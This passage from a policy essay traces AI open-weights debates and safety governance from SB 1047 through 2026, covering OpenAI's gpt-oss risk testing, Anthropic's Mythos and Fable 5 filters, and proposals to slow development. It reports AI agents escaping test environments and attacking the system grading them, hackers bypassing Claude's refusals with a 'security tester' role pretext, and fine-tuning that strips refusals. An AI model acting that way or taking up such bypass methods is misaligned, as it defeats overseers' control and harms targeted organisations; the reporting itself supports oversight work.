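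The shutdown duty alarmed people who worked on open models, since they could not switch off copies that others had downloaded. Critics read the early text as a ban on publishing the weights of any model large enough for the bill to cover. Wiener then amended the bill so that the duty applied only to copies the developer controlled.

A second problem was responsibility for altered models. The final bill required the original developer to take reasonable care over modified versions too, unless someone spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning and so became responsible instead. Removing a model's refusals cost a tiny fraction of that, so almost every altered version would have remained the original developer's responsibility. The bill's supporters intended this, because they thought developers should consider such changes before publishing the weights. Opponents objected that developers would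 face legal risk for the actions of strangers.

Mozilla (2024) submitted comments with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, and warned after the bill passed that it might seriously harm the "open-source ecosystem". LeCun and Ng also opposed it. In August Wiener made further concessions to industry critics. He dropped criminal penalties for lying in safety filings and a proposed state agency for frontier models, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

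The bill also contained a marginal-risk test, which excluded harms from information that people could reasonably get from public sources. Other large AI models did not count as public sources. A developer therefore could not have excused a dangerous model by arguing that a rival's model already provided the same information, and new releases would not have raised the baseline for measuring added risk.

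The legislature passed SB 1047 on 29 August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. His main objection was that the bill regulated models according to their size and cost, rather than anything about open models. He argued that it would burden large models doing harmless work, miss smaller, specialised ones that could be just as dangerous, and might give the public a false sense of security. This is a fair criticism of using cost to measure risk, but lawmakers had few better measures in 2024, when the best experiments could not distinguish a small danger from none. Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but does not require them to be able to shut down their models.

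## 2025: competition, shorter testing and OpenAI's return to open weights

### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through a problem at length before answering. R1 did about as well on tests of mathematics and programming as o1, a closed model that OpenAI had begun selling as a preview in September 2024. R1's licence let anyone use, alter and sell it.

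Supporters of restriction had hoped that advanced abilities would stay scarce if the leading American companies kept their weights private. R1 weakened that hope because DeepSeek, a company outside American control, published a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 within about four months, despite US limits on selling advanced chips to China. R1 shows how briefly private weights can protect a lead once a model is on sale. But rivals already knew that the approach worked, because OpenAI had announced o1's results and was selling access to it. Nobody knows how long DeepSeek would have needed if OpenAI had kept o1 to itself.

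R1 also strengthened the argument that openness attracts users. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at Stability AI, credits R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with reviving American interest in open models. By August 2025 developers had shared over 160,000 models derived from Qwen, compared with 140,000 from Meta's Llama and 38,000 from the French company Mistral's models. These counts measure experimentation more than everyday use, but by this measure China's Alibaba was ahead of Meta, the American company that had championed open weights.

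ActuIA reports that Sam Altman announced on 31 March that OpenAI would publish the weights of a reasoning model within the year. According to the headline of Goldman's (2025) article *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, the company wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history".

### Shorter tests and missing reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the work, who said the tests had also become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to a summary on Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One person still testing OpenAI's models called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

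Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's work on severe risks, defended the company's testing, saying that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", The Decoder reports. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published a few days after the newspaper story, says that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had built automated tests to keep up, and still used slower, expert-led studies to check that those tests measured the right things.

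This reasonably answers the comparison with GPT-4, which was a much bigger step than many of OpenAI's 2025 updates. It answers the complaint about thoroughness less well, because automated tests find only the problems that somebody has thought to look for. The story relied on unnamed sources, and it gives stronger evidence that testing shrank than that competition caused it.

Missing safety reports are easier to verify. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same week without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, add that other companies had published reports months late or not at all. A company may test a model without publishing the results, but outsiders then cannot judge them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology concluded that "voluntary commitments only go so far".

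OpenAI also stopped assessing whether new models could manipulate people on a large scale, a danger similar to the one that had led it to withhold GPT-2. It said it would rely on usage rules and monitoring instead. One safety researcher outside the company defended the change, arguing that the risk is hard to measure before release. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, welcomed the updated framework overall but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

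### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The same update gave critics firmer evidence that competition affected safety decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, for example by giving a novice real help with a known biological weapon, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. But if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger.

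OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that none of the company's safety promises were fixed.

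The last condition would restrain two closed developers, since they could not both relax their safeguards if each had to stay safer than the other. It is much less effective when the rival has published open weights, because the refusals in such a model are so easy to remove that almost any safeguard on OpenAI's servers would count as more protective.

Ten months later, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment from its 2023 policy. The commitment had required it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

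Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem: if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic accepted that this had not happened yet. It now separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from the stricter ones it thinks the whole industry needs. It promises to keep to the stricter ones only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI, by contrast, may do less if its rivals do less.

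Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons besides competition: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and no company could achieve the strongest security alone. In 2023 it had hoped to start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, but those policies were easy to copy at the time. Anthropic found the cost of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse reasonable, but doubted that it would stay reasonable at higher levels.

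### The race as a game

A simple game with invented numbers shows how two developers can both cut testing even though both would prefer that neither did. Suppose A and B compete for a market worth 10 points. If they release at the same time, they get 5 each. If one skips most of its tests and releases first, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each rushed release also lowers each company's score by an average of 2 points, through accidents and lost public trust.

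| | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by rushing whatever B does, because it gets 6 points instead of 5 if B tests fully, and 1 instead of 0 if B rushes. B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 1 point each, when they could have had 5 each by testing fully.

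This result holds only if a company gains more from rushing than it loses. Here it gains 3 points of the market and loses 2 points from harm. If being first gained only 1 point, because customers cared more about reliability, both companies would test fully. They would also test fully if courts or regulators made the company responsible bear 4 points of harm instead of 2. The table leaves out harm to the public, so the outcome for everyone else could be much worse than the companies' scores indicate.

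The game is also played only once, whereas real developers release models every few months and can respond to each other. If A rushes one release and B then rushes every later one, A gains 1 point now but loses 4 on each release after that. The threat of this deters A only if B can tell how carefully A tested, which is one reason missing safety reports matter even when the tests took place.

A third developer can make caution harder to sustain, because once somebody has published an equally capable model without safeguards, another careless release adds less harm. OpenAI's clause is based on this reasoning.

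Companies can also reassess the risks of continuing while competition remains just as strong, as OpenAI did in August 2026. It said it had paused two weeks of training and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This followed the break-in at Hugging Face and signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyber security. The company was also rewriting its framework.

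### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice. In June 2025, Altman said that a research breakthrough needed more time. In July, a week before the new launch date, he announced a further delay for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, as explaining that "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI could not retire the model if it turned out badly, as it could a closed model.

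OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Before release, it tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could, in tests described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Open-weight developers had usually reported only how often the official version of a model refused harmful requests. The OpenAI team instead imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build such a model from scratch.

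The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. They then made two specialised versions. For biology, they trained the model to search the web and gave it expert material, including laboratory instructions with deliberate errors for it to find. For cyber security, they trained it on 264 hacking-contest problems, in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

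They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below the High level. In biology, they also compared them with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of laboratory work | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
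| Finding errors in published laboratory instructions | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions about creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of them |
| Finding errors in unpublished instructions | Lower | Clearly higher than all of them |
| Professional hacking-contest problems | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | Both failed every time without hints | Not compared |

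These scores come from a near-final version of the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the released version also scored slightly below o3 on practical knowledge.

In biology, the retrained model did well on written questions but fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because the team had not retrained those models for harm or given them the same web tools. OpenAI had also cut some of the biology material in the training data by about half. This had no visible effect, as gpt-oss did as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without the same cut. *Deep Ignorance* tested a much stronger measure, the near-complete removal of such material.

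Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. The original model already complied with every request in those tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and web searches helped with only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge. This was reassuring about gpt-oss but not about later models, because developers were working hard to fix these weaknesses for ordinary customers.

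OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach the High level in either subject. The company also judged that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them significantly. It therefore had grounds for release based on both the model's absolute danger and its marginal risk.

### A standard the developer sets and applies

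Özcan and colleagues thought OpenAI's approach sensible but objected that it used "a moving target", depended on the company's own framework and had no outside oversight. The target moved during the review. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. When Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with its own model. The earlier release of these two Chinese companies' models had reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss.

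That was a correct use of marginal risk, but Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical levels without any single large step. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach those levels.

The absolute threshold should prevent this, but outsiders could not see where OpenAI had set it. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI models, reviewed the testing methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, and METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations fully met. The sixth asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, its reasons for them or how it had recorded them.

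METR's role was also limited. Outside experts improved the tests, but OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. OpenAI made the decision to publish the weights without asking METR whether it should. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and had to remove a reference to an early draft from its account before OpenAI approved the account.

Even so, OpenAI did more than its competitors. According to Özcan's group, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks and did not publish comparable tests. A shared standard would have constrained those two companies far more than OpenAI.

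### Meta's caution and the case against a permanent gap

Meta had been the main Western advocate of open weights, but it grew more cautious in 2025. It delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest planned open model, and suggested it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed because of "novel safety concerns". A year earlier, Zuckerberg had argued that open models would be safer than closed ones. Meta published weights again in 2026, but its change of tone showed how much of the open ecosystem depended on decisions one company could reverse.

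Brooks thought Meta and OpenAI were converging on the same unspoken policy of publishing models behind the frontier and keeping their best ones closed. OpenAI released GPT-5, its stronger closed model, two days after gpt-oss. Brooks feared that such a gap between open and closed models would lead to "digital feudalism", in which everyone else rents essential technology from a few companies and has no way to inspect or adapt it.

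He accepted that open models carry extra risks but objected to restricting them based on uncertain forecasts. He argued that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Some of those measures lie outside AI. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can check their customers, banks can block payments and security firms can repair software. He also thought that rules on licensing and liability favour closed developers, who can show that they control their models.

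The main problem with this argument, as with the US government's 2024 decision to monitor open models, is that the evidence may arrive after the weights have spread. Brooks partly answered this by suggesting that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release and document their decision, which would also address much of the criticism of gpt-oss. His claim that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages" was weaker, and a case from the following month put it in doubt.

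### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In September 2025 hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to attack about 30 organisations, including financial firms and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The company estimated that the AI had carried out 80–90% of the work without direct human control, according to CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic*. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

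The hackers got around Claude's trained refusals by telling it to act as an employee of a security company who was running tests. The pretext was plausible because a real tester would ask for many of the same things.

Closed access let Anthropic detect the attack but did not prevent it. The company said it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them, and warned affected organisations. The developer of an open-weight model could have done none of this if the hackers had run the model on their own computers. Anthropic's monitoring came too late for the organisations already breached, and nobody can count the campaigns that such monitoring misses.

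Most of what is known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its model was powerful and its monitoring worked. It did not name the targets or say what data the hackers might have taken. Michal Wozniak, an independent security analyst, dismissed the episode as advanced automation, though even on his account a closed model did much of the work in a real attack. He worried more about organisations adopting AI tools they poorly understand.

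The hackers could have downloaded R1, Kimi K2 or gpt-oss and avoided monitoring. They chose a closed model whose developer could watch them, presumably because it was better at the job. As open models improve, fewer attackers will have a reason to take that risk, and closed developers will catch fewer of them.

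## From April 2026: closed developers hold back their strongest models

Through its monitoring, Anthropic detected the hackers who used Claude Code only after they had broken into some of their targets. Seven months later the company had a model that was much better at attacking software, and it decided not to offer that model to the public.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model's skill at hacking came from its general ability to write and reason about code. In a few weeks of testing, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three finds that developers have since repaired:

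- A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had survived for 27 years. An attacker could crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
- In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into complete control of the machine.

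Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon, so it gave defenders a head start. Under Project Glasswing, eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, used the model for defensive security work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use it to scan their own and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and let open-source maintainers apply for access. Partners agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

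By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the new organisations included power, water and telecoms companies and health-care providers. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

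### What the exploit tests measured

Many software flaws only crash a program. To steal data or take over a machine, an attacker needs an *exploit*, code that uses a flaw to do something the program's owner never allowed. Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits and link them into complete attacks. No public test was hard enough to measure this ability in April, so the company relied on its own trials when it decided to withhold the model. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results from three harder tests in May.

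| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Take over V8, the part of Chrome that runs a web page's code, using one of 41 known flaws | Full control in 21 cases | None with the same tools; one model managed 2 with private software built around it |
| ExploitGym | Run forbidden code within two hours, using one of 898 known flaws in V8, Linux and other software | 157 successes | Claude Opus 4.6: 15 |
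| SCONE-bench | Find and exploit flaws in 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), in simulation | All 12, worth $35 million | Next best: about $20 million |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, breaks an attack into 16 capabilities and checks each one automatically. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview reliably escaped V8's *sandbox*, a barrier that stops a flaw in one place from giving access to the rest of the program. For one flaw, it wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones worked only by luck. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the test, had once discussed the same approach with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

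The first two tests gave the model a known flaw, so they measured only the later part of an attack. ExploitGym also switched off some of the usual defences, and Mythos Preview still failed on more than four-fifths of the tasks. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, but ExploitBench's creators checked the results. SCONE-bench has only 12 contracts, and one or two valuable ones account for much of the gap in dollars.

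Even so, a tenfold improvement on ExploitGym over a model from February is too large to attribute to the choice of test. It is also consistent with Mythos Preview's discovery of flaws in real software. Cheng and colleagues expected models this capable to become widely available within six to twelve months.

### OpenAI checks identities instead

OpenAI gave more people access to hacking tools but checked who they were. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity with a photograph of a government-issued document, and the models then refused fewer of their security requests. On 14 April OpenAI added higher tiers and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explains that this model could check a compiled program for flaws or malicious code without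 the source code.

OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request to its next model, GPT-5.5, for an exploit of a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The model refused an ordinary user, perhaps offering help with a scanner to find vulnerable versions, but gave a verified user a working exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with the roughly 40 organisations that had Mythos Preview. OpenAI said it wanted to "democratize access", but Willison (2026) noticed that its best security tools still required a separate application, and doubted that the top tier differed much from Glasswing. Access below that tier did differ, because automatic checks can admit far more defenders than negotiated partnerships can. They also admit more people whose intentions nobody has examined,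 since proof of identity shows little about what someone plans to do.

The two companies' methods later became more alike. DW reported that in late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to vetted partners first, at the US government's request. In October Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security professionals, who could apply for the one that suited their work. Anthropic still limited its newest Mythos models to organisations and professionals it had vetted.

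### Fable 5: the same model behind filters

On 9 June Anthropic tried to give the public most of what Mythos could do by releasing one new model under two names. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, and anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had filters around it.

The filters are separate AI systems that check each request and response. When they detect hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt at distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. *Behold Mythos!* also lists requests about building cutting-edge AI as a trigger. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train on the data.

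Anthropic and outside testers then looked for *jailbreaks*, which are ways of wording requests that get round a model's safeguards. A *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole range of forbidden tasks at once. Anthropic reported these results at launch:

- With the filters on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, but nobody in that test was trying to evade the filters.
- Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak.
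- The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.
- One outside partner sent single harmful requests, some reworded using 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of them.

A government or criminal group could spend far more than a thousand hours on an attack, and the British result suggests that longer attacks might succeed. Anthropic also thought that nobody could rule out universal jailbreaks. Its strategy, which only a closed developer can use, was to make them so slow and expensive that it would catch users before they did much harm.

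The filters affected legitimate users too. More than 95% of sessions never used the weaker model, but some users were affected far more than others. If one user in fifty were a biologist who triggered the filter in every session, and everyone else triggered it in 2% of theirs, the overall rate would still be only about 4%. At launch, Fable 5 handed most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, and Anthropic warned users to expect frequent handovers during routine security work. The company planned to give a small number of life scientists a version without the biology and chemistry filters.

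*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside evaluators could not fully test the model because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the handover rate was 100%. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would have stored them for a month. In 2019, researchers had complained that they could not check OpenAI's claims about GPT-2. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its filters still made its abilities harder to check.

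### Eighteen days under an export order

Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department, signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

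The government did not publish its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed some of the filters. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

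Anthropic replied with a marginal-risk argument. It found that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which no American licence could keep from foreigners. If that is right, foreign hackers could get elsewhere whatever the order denied them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and officials may have feared that one gap in the filters would lead to larger ones. But nobody has published evidence that the Amazon method unlocked anything unique to Fable 5.

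The order's legal basis was also uncertain. It relied on a law about emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep goods from the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this surprised lawyers because Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had also said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

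Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) asks why the government singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected a connection with a dispute in February, when the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The government could not dispel that suspicion with a private letter and no published reasoning.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards but returned first because the government knew who would be using it. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

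By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless programming more often. The company promised officials earlier access to future models, in line with a voluntary testing scheme the White House set up on 2 June.

Anthropic also started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic said the Amazon method would have scored very low on the first criterion. Anthropic wanted the power to block unsafe models to come from a law with clear and public procedures, but it did not object to government vetoes in general.

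### Who is protected first

Calling a product too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, as OpenAI's critics had said about GPT-2. Anthropic gained attention from Mythos Preview, and in November it raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market flotation on record. But the case for caution was much stronger than in 2019, because university researchers had built two of the exploit tests and the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had real flaws to repair.

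A private company's choice of whom to protect is harder to defend. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He was writing about the speed of development, but the question applies equally to the choice of partners. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials and suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. But government involvement did not make the choice neutral. When Mythos 5 returned in June, some American organisations got it first, and foreign partners had to wait.

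Glasswing also favoured large companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and all five had free early use of Mythos Preview, which smaller competitors could not buy. The model had the highest scores of any on a range of ordinary programming tests, so the advantage could extend beyond security if partners used it more widely.

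The main reply is that these companies make software that almost everyone uses. If Google repairs a flaw in Chrome, a small business that has never heard of Glasswing is safer after the next update. The same is true of Linux, and this wide use is a better reason to start with such partners than their size. But these repairs don't help a small hospital or town council with a flaw in software written only for it. Such organisations could use Fable 5, whose filters often interrupted security work, or apply for OpenAI's verified access. Anthropic's later expansions narrowed this gap, but they favoured organisations where an attack would affect the most people, so small defenders were still likely to be among the last to get access.

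### From limiting release to slowing training

Limits on release do not prevent harm that a model does before it is released. During the summer, several companies' models escaped internal test environments and in some cases broke into real systems, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Developers therefore began to slow work on the models themselves.

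OpenAI paused training twice in response to specific failures. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. It stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a more general slowdown. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had greatly sped up progress since the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system grading them. The agents did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could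 take over much of the internet.

He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 researchers could study real deception and cheating, so extra time would be useful. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check what it does. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
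2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agreed that competition was pushing companies towards recklessness, but pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Anthropic was about to sell shares and had just had two profitable quarters. A limit on the pace of development can benefit the leading company, which is a good reason for someone else to set it. Outside evaluators make a company's promises easier to check, but they don't decide what the limit should be.

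On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation on risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators and the pace of AI development. He also announced what Anthropic was already doing. Some news reports treated these measures as a single delay, but they affect different stages of a model's life:

| Stage | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the next model | Delayed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January |
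| Use by its own staff | Limited one frontier model while it improved monitoring and controls |
| Building later models | Will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model for this |
| Release to the public | Paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve |

Amodei said no incident had caused the pretraining delay. Its main purpose was to better protect the model's weights and improve its *alignment*, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. He said he might extend the delay if progress by January was too slow. He still opposed stopping AI development altogether, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

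Some readers suspected that the delay was less of a sacrifice than it seemed. Under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably bring out a whistleblower. Anthropic's outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, might be able to settle the question if they can see the company's training schedule. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, though one day's share price is weak evidence of the true cost.

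### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much later dangerous abilities would arrive. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate as two to three days.

The group used a simulation of AI progress, in which AI does a growing share of AI research, to estimate how long each measure would delay certain milestones. These include an AI that can fully automate AI research and, later, an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

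| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before each new model helps build later ones | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| The same wait set at 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The pretraining delay has a much smaller effect because it postpones one training run while the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods in smaller experiments and apply what they learn to the later run. A waiting period, by contrast, applies to each new model and slows the use of better models to build better ones, which is the main source of acceleration in the simulation.

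These figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and they depend on the assumption that AI will eventually do most AI research. The estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait also assume, generously, that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Even if the true figure were a week, most of the six weeks would be lost.

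The AI Futures Project wants a much larger slowdown. It thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it favours pausing AI research while governments negotiate an international agreement. Its estimate also leaves out the reasons Anthropic gave for the delay. Six weeks of security work could prevent theft of the weights even if dangerous abilities arrive only three days later.

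## Mid-2026: how much time restriction buys

Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public could protect people only until somebody published an open-weight model that was equally good at hacking. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues guessed that this would take six to twelve months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, published its first estimate of how far open models were behind closed ones.

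### Seventy tasks and a simulated company

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI first gave them 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Eighteen of the tasks needed only a technical background, and eight would normally need at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at every task.

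At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

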